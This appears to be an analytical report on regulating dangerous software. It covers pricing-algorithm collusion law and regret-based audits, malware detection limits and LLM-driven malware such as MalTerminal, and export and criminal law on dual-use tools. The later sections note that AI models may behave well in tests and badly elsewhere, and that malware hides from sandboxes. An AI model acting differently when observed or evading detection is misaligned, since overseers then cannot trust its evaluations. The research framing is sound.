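
Recent American laws mostly deal with a different problem, in which competitors use the same pricing service.

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the state's competition statute, the Cartwright Act. According to the consulting firm Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis*, it prohibits using or distributing "common pricing algorithms" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing firms to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The law defines an algorithm very broadly ("any methodology") and does not expressly exempt systems that rely only on public data, but the word "common" limits it to methods that two or more people use. Conspiracies to restrain trade were already illegal, so the ban on coercion adds more to existing law.

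New York's Senate Bill S7882, signed in October 2025, prohibits residential landlords from using software that performs a "coordinating function". According to Secretariat, this means landlords may not rely on recommendations from algorithms that pool competitors' data. The law covers rents, lease terms and occupancy levels, and it also binds the companies that perform the coordinating function. A prosecutor need not show that the landlords agreed on a rent, so the law is fully a feature-based ban, with pooled data as the banned feature.

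RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The department had accused it of helping landlords share confidential information and align their rents. Under the consent judgment, the software may no longer use competing landlords' non-public data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least twelve months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competing users. These terms regulate a learned system through its inputs and training data. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance, so the authorities do not have to rely on the company's own account of what data went into the model.

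The department also settled its case against Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors and sells them reports that compare their businesses. That case was about shared data, and would have raised the same issue even if Agri Stats had compiled its reports by hand.

All four measures therefore deal with shared data, shared software or both, and California's also covers coercion. None of them stops a seller from running its own learning program on its own sales and its rivals' published prices. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises AB 325 for this gap, arguing that it covers only explicit collusion through shared tools. Calvano's programs, which learned to punish price cuts without a common supplier, would be legal in California.

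Federal courts still look for an agreement. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on pricing algorithms. Guests had sued Las Vegas casino hotels that used the same software from Cendyn. The court upheld the dismissal because the hotels' separate decisions to use the software did not amount to an agreement.

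The Third Circuit has revived a similar case against casino hotels that used Cendyn's Rainmaker software. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) lists allegations that the court found suggestive of a conspiracy: the hotels kept prices high while occupancy fell, even though empty rooms also meant fewer gamblers; each hotel knew that its competitors used Rainmaker; and a former Cendyn vice-president encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The court did not require the plaintiffs to explain how the algorithm worked. That makes such cases easier to bring, but it also makes them depend more on what people knew and said than on the software's design.

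### Is shared data the right feature to ban?

Harrington is one of the main critics of these remedies. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), he finds existing law inadequate for shared pricing software, but also finds that the proposed remedies do not properly account for the software's benefits and may not prevent the harm. In the title of a further critique, published in 2026, he argues that the solution is not to restrict data sharing.

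Part of his reasoning appears in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, where Harrington (2026) asks why a firm would give a pricing company its confidential data. Plaintiffs often argue that no firm would do so unless its competitors had promised to do the same. Harrington replies that a hotel may want better prices, which a specialist can provide even if no other hotel signs up. The hotel also doesn't learn its competitors' secrets, because it receives a recommended price and training is too complex for anyone to work back from that price to the data behind it. A hotel could therefore decide independently to share its data.

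He also distinguishes three ways such a company can harm customers. Its clients may agree, through it, to fix prices. They may agree to exchange information in a way that weakens competition. Or the company may build a high markup into its recommendations without its clients' knowledge. Limits on data directly address the exchange of information, but they do less to prevent a markup, because a company could add one using only public data and each client's own records.

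The markup also raises a problem for Harrington's earlier claim that collusive and useful properties are distinct. In his model of shared pricing software, the company chooses prices to maximise its clients' joint profits. Each client can leave and undercut the rest, but it then loses the software's ability to track demand. The more demand varies, the more that ability is worth, and the higher the markup clients will accept before they leave. Banning demand tracking would therefore remove the benefit along with the danger, although legislators could still ban the markup.

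Harrington would look for the markup by checking how prices depend on adoption, meaning the share of competitors that use the software. If the clients have an agreement, their prices should rise as more competitors adopt the software; otherwise, their average price should stay about the same. In dynamic testing, an investigator with access to the algorithm could vary the adoption rate and see whether the recommended prices rise across most demand conditions. A plaintiff could get that access only after a court had let the case proceed, but public data on prices and adoption might be enough to support a complaint.

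Other theoretical work is more supportive of the data restrictions. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) compare sellers that each design their own algorithm with sellers that use an algorithm from a common supplier. Sharing information harms customers more when the sellers use a common supplier. It also lowers total welfare in that case, but raises it when the sellers design their own algorithms. The difference comes from the supplier's objective, which makes the sellers' prices reinforce each other more strongly.

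This suggests that neither shared data nor shared software is the best feature to ban by itself. New York's law, which targets software that pools competitors' data, fits the finding better than a general ban on data sharing would. A more direct feature to ban is the objective of maximising competing clients' joint profits. If a supplier programs that objective into its software, an inspector may be able to find it in the code. But the supplier could then give the software a different stated goal with much the same effect, so an inspector would still need something like the adoption test.

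### Does competitive learning require an exchange of information?

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) make a more general objection in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They argue that competent learning programs inevitably pass useful information to each other, so a law against all such exchange would also ban programs that compete.

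The argument requires a definition of competent learning. A program has no *swap regret* if, after many rounds, it could not have earned noticeably more per round by replacing one of its actions with another on every occasion it took that action. The next step is to compare the program's earnings with what it would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout. If the program earned more, its changes of action must have followed changes in its surroundings, so its choices carried valuable information about what the other players were doing.

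They illustrate the idea with a program that has three possible actions, and conditions that change halfway through. Over 100 rounds, the payoffs per round would be:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–50 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 51–100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Assume the program never has swap regret. It must play A for the first 50 rounds, since conditions might never change, which earns it 25 points. After the change, it can play A at most 25 more times, because any more would wipe out A's earlier gains and the program would have done better to replace A with C throughout. It cannot switch to C now, because B pays more. So it plays B at least 25 times and finishes with at least 25 points. No single action, repeated for all 100 rounds, would have earned more than 0.

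The full proof replaces the changing conditions with an opponent that is also learning. The theorem covers every program without swap regret that plays against a "smooth" learner, one that shifts only gradually towards a slightly better action. For each such pair, the proof constructs games in which play never settles into a state where neither side benefits from this information. Several standard learning algorithms are smooth in this sense.

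In the theorem, each program receives only what its own possible actions would have earned, never its rivals' actions. Deleting rivals' prices from a program's inputs would therefore not prevent collusive pricing. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators should separate information that programs need to optimise from information that predictably supports high prices, and should judge programs by their results.

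The theorem is less damaging to the laws now in force. The California and New York statutes are not worded as complete bans on algorithms, although the researchers describe them, and the Justice Department's remedy for RealPage, that way. A shop that trains its own program on its own sales does not pool competitors' data or use a common pricing algorithm. The theorem concerns information that a program can infer from its own results, which is different from landlords' confidential rents passing through RealPage's servers. The researchers recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, and the laws provide some of that scrutiny.

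The games in the proof are also worst cases, as the researchers acknowledge. They cite other work showing that common learning algorithms settle at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the others', in some auctions and in some markets where sellers compete on price. At a Nash equilibrium, this kind of information has no value. The theorem rules out a requirement that algorithms be independent of each other in every market. This would be an obstacle for a legislator who wanted to extend the current laws to independent learners.

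### Auditing the prices instead of the program

Swap regret can also serve as a test for collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that doesn't require the program's code or a laboratory. The seller's program keeps a log of its prices and sales, which the auditor uses to estimate how much more the seller would have earned by systematically replacing one price with another. The paper calls this amount calibrated regret, another name for swap regret.

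One of their examples, scaled up to dollars, shows how it works. A seller and its rival offer similar products, and the seller's cost is $1 per unit. Each of 1,000 customers values each product at somewhere between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely. The rival charges $6.60. The seller can recognise customers who value both products at $5 or less, and charges them $3.00. It charges everyone else $6.60, in line with its rival. Its expected profits are:

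| Pricing policy | Profit from low-value customers | Profit from the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy: $3.00 and $6.60 | $200 | $1,580 | $1,780 |
| Best single price for everyone: $5.21 | $0 | $1,773 | $1,773 |
| $6.00 wherever the seller charged $6.60 | $200 | $1,711 | $1,911 |

The seller seems to be doing well compared with the best single price, because its special offer makes up for what it loses by not undercutting its rival. An auditor who made only this comparison would pass it. The missed profit shows up when we replace only the $6.60 price, which a competing seller would have cut. The best replacement, $5.21, would bring the total to $1,973, so the seller's calibrated regret is $193, or about 19 cents per customer.

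The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller that kept its price high only because it feared retaliation will show regret, even if no one ever cut a price or was punished. The test is one answer to Breyer's difficulty, because it gives a firm a definite way to set prices without regard to its competitors' reactions. It also holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully keep prices high out of the same fear. The test also catches high prices that result from bad learning. Asker's memoryless programs would fail badly, because a slightly lower price would have won them the whole market.

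Sellers could meet a requirement to pass the audit, because programs with low regret already exist. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews simple methods that achieve low regret whatever the other players do. Some common methods do not, such as always picking the action with the best record so far, a rule closely related to Q-learning without memory. This rule can earn nothing over a sequence of rounds in which either of two fixed actions would have earned a payoff about half the time. The methods that work choose partly at random. A regulator who required sellers to pass the audit would therefore push them towards certain update rules without having to name any.

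The auditor also has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the 2024 version, the program had to give every possible price some chance of appearing in every round, so an honest shop that never charges $13 because it thinks the number unlucky would fail. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For prices that the seller never tries, its audit assumes the highest regret that the data allow, and the seller passes if even that regret is low.

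A more serious weakness is that the auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's costs, and passes the seller if its regret would be low for at least one cost in that range. Suppose the seller in the example, whose true cost is $1, charged all its customers $6.60. That would be the best reply to the rival's $6.60 for a firm with a cost of about $3.78, so the seller would pass if the auditor considered costs of up to $4 plausible. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning programs that had arrived at high prices showed high regret when the auditor had a narrow and accurate cost range, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. Their solution is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that a per se rule was supposed to avoid.

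The audit also covers only one run of a program in one market. A program could pass for a year and then collude when a new rival arrives, so the researchers want sellers to keep passing the audit, and it cannot replace a check before sale.

### Collusion that the audits miss

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of collusion in which each firm's own record looks competitive. It arises in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The seller earns more when the bids vary independently than when they move together, because independent bids are more likely to include a high one. For example, if two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but 1/2 when they always rise and fall together. Each bidder bids the same amounts equally often in both cases.

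A test that examines one bidder's record at a time therefore cannot detect the coordination, however much data it uses. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will also flag 5% of colluding ones. Regret audits miss the coordination for a different reason. Honest bids in this model already vary in ways the auditor cannot explain, which produces some regret. Bidding in step does not produce more, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders also passes colluding ones. This second result is less secure because it assumes that the unexplained variation is noise and not a sensible response to something the auditor cannot see, and because the researchers checked part of it by simulation without proving it in general.

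Such coordination could arise without a plan if two firms build their bidding agents on the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers, each with three different prompts. After controlling for everything an auditor could observe about the orders, they found an average correlation of 0.053 between bids from two agents on the same model, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. The effect was small, and it faded when the researchers raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random. They estimate revenue losses of up to about 10% for a group of five bidders, but those estimates come from a cryptocurrency auction in which the correlations are far higher and the bidders do not run language models. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not show that language models cause losses that large.

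Comparing bidders with each other would reveal the pattern, but not its cause. In the cryptocurrency auction, the pairs whose bids matched most closely often belonged to one operator that lawfully bid under several names. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspirators. Grouping 40 bidding identities into 23 operators more than tripled a standard index of market concentration.

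For language models, that count would have to include which model each firm uses, a design feature that an inspector could check without watching any bids. But AB 325 would not forbid two firms from independently choosing the same model, even if a court treated it as a common pricing algorithm, because nobody would have conspired or coerced anyone.

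## Can malware be recognised by what it contains?

Computer security has tried for longer than any other field to sort dangerous software from harmless software by its features. Malware, short for malicious software, includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and Jiang, 2026) cites Microsoft's report that the company blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.

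No team of analysts could read that many files, so scanners classify them automatically. A scanner that blocks a file for what it contains works much like a feature-based ban. Unlike competition authorities, its designers have large collections of files that experts have labelled malicious or harmless, so they can measure how well a feature separates the two groups, and for how long.

### What a scanner can examine

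The simplest method uses signatures. An analyst finds a short sequence of bytes that occurs in one piece of malware and nowhere else, and the scanner blocks every file that contains it. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a virus that puts the number 1234567 at the start of each program it infects. A checker can refuse to run any program that begins with that number. This check will almost never stop a harmless program, but it becomes useless once somebody changes the number.

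To find malware that nobody has seen before, researchers train classifiers on static features, which can be measured without running the file. Examples are the file's size, the readable text inside it, the system functions it uses and its entropy (how random its bytes look). High entropy often means the author has compressed or encrypted the code. Compression and encryption are common in malware but do no harm in themselves.

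The alternative is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and record what it does. The report lists the programs the file started, the files it created or deleted, and the system settings it changed. A sandbox run is a form of dynamic testing, unlike a check for signatures or static features, which are design features.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He had proved in 1984 that no program can identify every virus without error.

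Suppose somebody has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always returns the correct answer, either "virus" or "not a virus". Now consider a program C that runs D on C's own code and then acts against the answer:

- If D returns "virus", C stops without infecting anything. C is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
- If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program. C is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

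A perfect detector is never wrong, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this result to nearly every question about behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, which kind it is. An inspector can always check a program's design features, for example by searching its text for the word "if", but no general check exists for its dispositions.

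In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist Evans shows why a perfect virus detector is impossible. If we add an instruction to infect a file to the end of any program P that infects nothing, the combined program will infect the file only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can work that out for every program. The same argument applies if we replace the infection with some other behaviour, such as cutting a price.

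Running a program does not settle whether it is a virus because, as Cohen points out, viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. Under his definition, even a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus when someone uses it to build a new version of itself. The compiler does this only on certain inputs, so an observer who tries others will see nothing unusual. Recognising the inputs that matter leads back to the problem Cohen had already proved unsolvable.

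### What the proofs leave open

The proofs cover all possible programs, including ones written to contradict the detector, and show that every detector gets at least one program wrong. They do not establish how often a detector is wrong about the programs people actually write, and Evans notes that it could still be right nearly all the time.

Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, in which case it would run forever. Evans adds that this is hopeless in practice, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has more possible states than the known universe has atoms.

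Very small systems, however, are easy to check completely. Calvano's pricing programs distinguished only 225 situations, so once training has stopped, an inspector can list the price a program would charge in each. A large neural network is hard to inspect because nobody can try all the possible inputs. Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle there either, since a single pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps and always finishes.

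A checker can also be useful if people tolerate some mistakes. A scanner could avoid missing any virus by blocking everything, or avoid stopping any harmless program by blocking nothing, but useful scanners fall between these extremes. Cohen himself suggested accepting false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. He proposed looking for events that are rare in normal use, which amounts to choosing features with a high likelihood ratio.

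He also warned that an attacker who knows the threshold for raising an alarm can stay below it. This is a bigger problem for legislators than for antivirus companies. A company can keep its criteria secret and change them quickly, but a legislature has to publish a ban before it can fairly punish anyone for breaking it.

Another option is to restrict which programs may run. Cohen describes a system that can only display files. Its users cannot spread a virus because nothing on it can modify a file. Many programming languages use a milder restriction, rejecting any program that fails an automatic check. Programs that pass are free of certain kinds of error, but the check also rejects some programs that would have run correctly. A regulator could go further and require developers to supply a mathematical proof that their program obeys a rule. Checking such a proof is much easier than analysing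 an arbitrary program.

Such restrictions make a system less useful. Cohen thought that a very limited system might suit a fixed database or an email service, but not software development. The same trade-off would apply to AI. A small table of prices could satisfy a strict verification rule, but a general-purpose language model could not, unless somebody finds a way to prove that it has the required property.

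None of these options settles what counts as malicious. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner installed on purpose, or something a user knowingly accepted in exchange for another service. The program could do the same thing in all three cases. Legislators who try to define intrusion software face the same problem.

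### How quickly features go out of date

Saul and colleagues measured how well detectors based on static features and on behaviour keep working over time. They used BODMAS, a collection of Windows files that records when each file first appeared. Sandbox reports were available for 50,090 of the malicious files and 40,803 of the harmless ones. The researchers grouped these files by month, from September 2019 to September 2020. They trained the detectors on the first month's files and tested them on the following twelve months, so the detectors had to judge newer files than those they had learned from, as they would in real use.

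The static classifier was a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To build a behavioural detector, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, write rules describing suspicious actions in the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious files. It wrote 13,998 rules, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the malware they came from and flagged no harmless files in a validation set. Their combined system, Trident, takes a majority vote of the static classifier, the rules and Gemini's classification of the behaviour report.

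The main score in the study is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. For example, a detector that raises no false alarms but misses one in six malicious files scores 0.91.

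The static classifier ended at about that level. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year, entirely because it missed more malware. Trident's F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year.

For the first eight months, the static classifier scored one or two percentage points higher than the behavioural rules, even when Gemini helped with the rules' unclear cases. Then its score dropped sharply, partly because new malware families (groups of related programs) grew from 3% of the malware in the first test month to 15% in the last. But the classifier also got worse at recognising families it had trained on, missing about 4% of their files at the start and 15% at the end. The rules with Gemini's help missed between 3% and 7% throughout.

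Saul and colleagues explain that a routine update can change a file's size or text, even if its author isn't trying to evade detection. Inventing a new way to do the damage takes more work. One malware family in the data first appeared four months after the training period. The static classifier labelled a file from this family harmless, but several rules flagged it because it behaved like malware from three older families. A good rule describes an action that is part of the harm, while static features mostly just accompany it.

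The averages over all twelve months show a different weakness in behavioural rules. The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | F1 | Likelihood ratio (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.964 | 59 |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 | 390 |
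| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.1% | 0.966 | 940 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 | 1,200 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 | 3,200 |

The rules alone flagged 16 times as many harmless files as the static classifier did, yet the two have almost the same F1 score. False alarms have little effect on F1 here because more than half of the files in the dataset are malicious. In ordinary use, harmless files vastly outnumber malware. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, only about 6% of the files flagged by the rules alone would be malware, compared with 48% for the static classifier and 76% for Trident.

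Some false alarms occur because harmless programs sometimes do suspicious things. Gemini classified one harmless program as malware partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers made this a rule and tested it on 7,006 harmless files, it flagged 158. They could discard the rule only because they had thousands of files known to be harmless.

The rules also missed malware whose behaviour reports contained very little. Some of these files had crashed in the sandbox, and malware authors try to make their programs detect a sandbox and do nothing there. This doesn't affect a static classifier, because it never runs the file. Trident did best because the two methods tend to fail on different files.

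Monthly retraining also kept the static classifier accurate. Each month, the researchers added a random 1% of the previous month's files, correctly labelled, to the training data, and the average F1 rose to 0.978, close to Trident's. The static features were therefore still informative, but the classifier's way of combining them had gone out of date. A legislature could not revise a statute every month, but it could let an agency update the list of banned features. The agency would need a steady supply of newly labelled examples.

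The advantage of behaviour is less certain than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Gemini is several years newer than the malware, so information about later developments may have influenced the rules it wrote. Saul and colleagues checked several dozen of its responses and found no sign that it had memorised the labels, but this would not rule out more general hindsight. They also cite a 2025 study by Kaya and others, which found that many classifiers trained on behaviour had picked up accidental patterns and failed on real-world data. A detector that learns patterns specific to one sandbox can go out of date, just as a static detector does.

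In this experiment, static features were precise but quickly became outdated. Behavioural features stayed useful for longer, but the tester had to run the program to detect them, and the program had to misbehave during the test.

### Malware that gets its instructions from a language model

All these methods assume that the harmful code is somewhere in the file. In *LABScon25 Replay* (2025), Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, presented malware whose files do not contain it. One of their discoveries, MalTerminal, is a Windows program that contacts OpenAI's GPT-4 while running and has it write the harmful code, which could be ransomware or a tool that gives an attacker control of the computer. A signature for the harmful code cannot match the file, because the code does not exist until the program runs.

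The file still contains other evidence. To use a commercial language model, a program normally needs a prompt and an access key, which identifies the customer's account. Much of this malware contains both. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

A key alone is weak evidence of malware, because most of those files were harmless software whose developers had leaked their keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The prompts were more informative, since the purpose of a request for ransomware is clear from its wording. The SentinelLABS researchers found MalTerminal by using a small language model to judge whether the prompts they had collected were malicious. The keys are still useful after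 detection, as the malware may stop working if the AI company cancels them.

Other researchers, at Cisco's security research group Talos, have since turned this approach into a general tool. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how it looks for such traces in data about files, without downloading or running the files. The tool treats AI-related text as only a first indication, and looks for combinations of traces that suggest the program actually uses a model in an attack. Fetterman writes that attackers "inevitably" leave these traces, but a search for traces cannot establish that, because it finds only malware that has left some.

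CLOSEDQUORUM was one of the first programs that Talos described with this tool. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that it presents four commercial language models with a fixed menu of harmful actions, written by the program's author, and carries out whichever action gets the most votes. An inspector who found the menu would know what the program might do, but not which action the models would choose next. An inspector examining MalTerminal would have only the prompt as evidence.

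Attackers also use language models to write malware in advance. The harmful code is then in the file, but it may be different every time. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in from June 2026 in which the attacker used an AI-written script to collect information about a company's network. The script had never appeared before, so no existing signature matched it. But its actions were familiar, and the article recommends looking for those instead.

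### How common is it?

So far, researchers have found such malware mostly in collections of samples and rarely on victims' computers. There is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing a company's defences (The Hacker News, 2025). The earliest known case from a real attack is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025.

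The best figures come from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, looked for them on the company's customers' computers, and found 12 (3%). The rest appeared to exist only in research collections and test environments. Many were demonstrations, and some had no real connection to AI beyond the name of a famous AI product.

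Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that other researchers believe a language model helped to write. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as contacting a language model while running. The company's existing tools, including sandboxes and behavioural analysis, detected them all. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware, not how the malware runs. That conclusion fits these 12 samples but not MalTerminal or CLOSEDQUORUM.

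The study covers only one company's customers, and its data from their computers end in June 2025, a month before the LAMEHUG report. Talos has published newer cases. In *NIK C2*, Raghuprasad (2026) reports that Talos had observed attackers using control software with built-in AI. In *Appraisal by AI*, Fetterman (2026) describes VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and then uses language models to rank its victims' most valuable assets. These reports show that the technique has spread beyond demonstrations, but not how common it has become.

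### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A malware author knows what the program is for and tries to hide that purpose. Even MalTerminal contains a written request for the code its author wanted. Inspectors can therefore look for evidence of the author's purpose. But an AI developer may intend no harm and still not know how the finished model will behave in an unusual situation. Harrington's two managers were in this position when their pricing programs learned to collude.

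In some ways this makes the regulator's job easier. An honest developer can hand over training records and has no reason to disguise a model as a different one. Static features might stay informative for longer than they do for malware, because malware writers change their programs to escape detection. But some of the ageing that Saul and colleagues describe happens without deceit, since ordinary updates also change a file's features, and AI developers often change their designs. Even an honest developer cannot disclose a disposition that nobody has discovered.

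The lack of labelled examples is a more serious problem. Saul and colleagues could calculate false alarm rates because experts had already sorted tens of thousands of files into malicious and harmless. No comparable collection exists for AI models with and without a dangerous disposition, especially one that has never shown itself, so a regulator cannot discard a bad rule as the researchers discarded the one about proxy settings. A regulator could test a model's behaviour instead of guessing from its design, but the model may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere, just as some malware does nothing in a sandbox.

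MalTerminal also shows that the harmful part of a system can lie outside the file that a scanner examines. Its code came from GPT-4, which also answered ordinary questions for millions of people. The prompt in MalTerminal's file shows what its author wanted, but an inspector who opened GPT-4's weights would find only billions of numbers, with no prompt, key or menu of actions.

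## How have laws defined dangerous dual-use software?

Dangerous software is especially hard to define in law when it is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A 2013 export control defines hacking tools partly by a technical feature. A 2026 British offence depends on what someone made or adapted a program to do. The EU's new ban on "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, also covers general-purpose systems that lack adequate safeguards.

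### The export control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Each country applies the shared list through its own law, usually by requiring exporters to get a licence. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) says the members wanted to protect activists and dissidents whose governments were spying on their computers.

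To meet the definition, software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" to run instructions supplied from outside.

Exporters need a licence for equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology to develop intrusion software, but not for the intrusion software itself. If a company sells spyware to a foreign police force, for example, the program that ends up on a suspect's phone is the intrusion software, and the company needs a licence for the system that officers use to install and control it.

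The apparent reason for this structure, which Bratus and colleagues take from the campaign group Privacy International, is that controls on malware itself would hinder researchers who exchange samples and look for new vulnerabilities. Bratus and colleagues share that concern but think the structure makes things worse, because researchers now also need to exchange the tools that find vulnerabilities and generate attacks automatically, and the control covers those tools.

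### Why a "standard" path depends on intent

Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, accepts the appeal of judging a technology by its technical properties, which avoids having to work out what its maker intended. He argues that the execution-path test still depends on intent, because a path is standard only in the sense that the developers meant the program to follow it, and nothing in the code marks it as standard.

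Suppose a program has a flaw that lets an overlong file name overwrite part of its memory. An attacker can send a file name that contains instructions and makes the program jump to them. An administrator who cannot wait for the official fix can replace the start of the faulty function with a jump to a corrected version. Both changes divert the program from its developers' code to instructions from outside, but the computer's owner wanted only the administrator's change.

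Defining the standard path as the one a program usually takes doesn't help. Bratus points out that programs also have to handle rare conditions correctly, and that many keep old features hardly anyone uses. Attackers have exploited such features, and the developers explained only afterwards that they had never meant them to work that way, in some cases more than 20 years after writing them.

Debuggers, which let a programmer pause a running program and change what it does next, also modify the execution path. The Wassenaar members foresaw this and exempted debuggers, along with hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine) and reverse engineering tools. But a list of exempt products is never complete. Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and redirecting other programs' functions, is a standard tool for security patching and monitoring, yet Bratus and colleagues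 argue that it fits the definitions of both intrusion software and a controlled tool. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by modifying the operating system's execution path, and it let people protect their computers before Microsoft offered a solution.

Defensive tools are therefore almost as likely as attack tools to meet the execution-path test, so the definition has to distinguish them mainly by its other part, about avoiding detection or defeating countermeasures. Bratus thinks that this part hardly narrows the definition either, because defenders also have to defeat protections. Ransomware, for instance, uses protective measures to stop victims from recovering their files. His argument is convincing for research tools but less so for ordinary updates, which a computer's owner installs without defeating anything. Where this part of the definition does exclude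 harmless software, it relies on the words "specially designed", which refer to a purpose.

Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead. Roughly, this is software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator has given informed permission. Surveillance is impossible unless the data reach the person spying, so transmission is a better behaviour to regulate. The definition still depends on people's intentions, though, because it refers to permission and because one of its exceptions covers data that a system provides as part of "routine and expected behavior", a phrase with much the same difficulty as "standard execution path".

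Supporters of the control can reply that a licence requirement is milder than a ban. Officials reviewing an application can consider who the buyer is, so an overbroad definition may delay a harmless exporter and add paperwork without taking the product off the market. This defence is reasonable for a large company with export lawyers, but weaker for an independent researcher who wants to send a colleague abroad a working demonstration of a flaw before criminals find the flaw.

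The members amended the control in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software that only delivers authorised updates. They also narrowed the reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", but kept the execution-path test in the technical definition. The United States began applying the amended control in March 2022, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The exemptions to the control therefore increasingly depend on what an item is for and whether its use is authorised.

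### The British offence on image generators

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines illegal tools for generating child sexual abuse images by their purpose. A person commits an offence by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating such images, or in facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

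A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover a model's weights, a small file that modifies a model, or a website that runs a model. The definition mentions no technical feature. If someone copies an ordinary image model and fine-tunes the copy to produce abuse images, the two models will have the same architecture and very similar weights, but only the copy is illegal.

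The section does not separately require prosecutors to prove intent or knowledge. For makers, the words "for use" seem to supply the mental element, since people make a thing for a use only if they have that use in mind. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator, but not those accused of making one, have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received a generator without asking for it also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet companies that unknowingly store a generator for a user are not liable if they promptly remove it once they find out.

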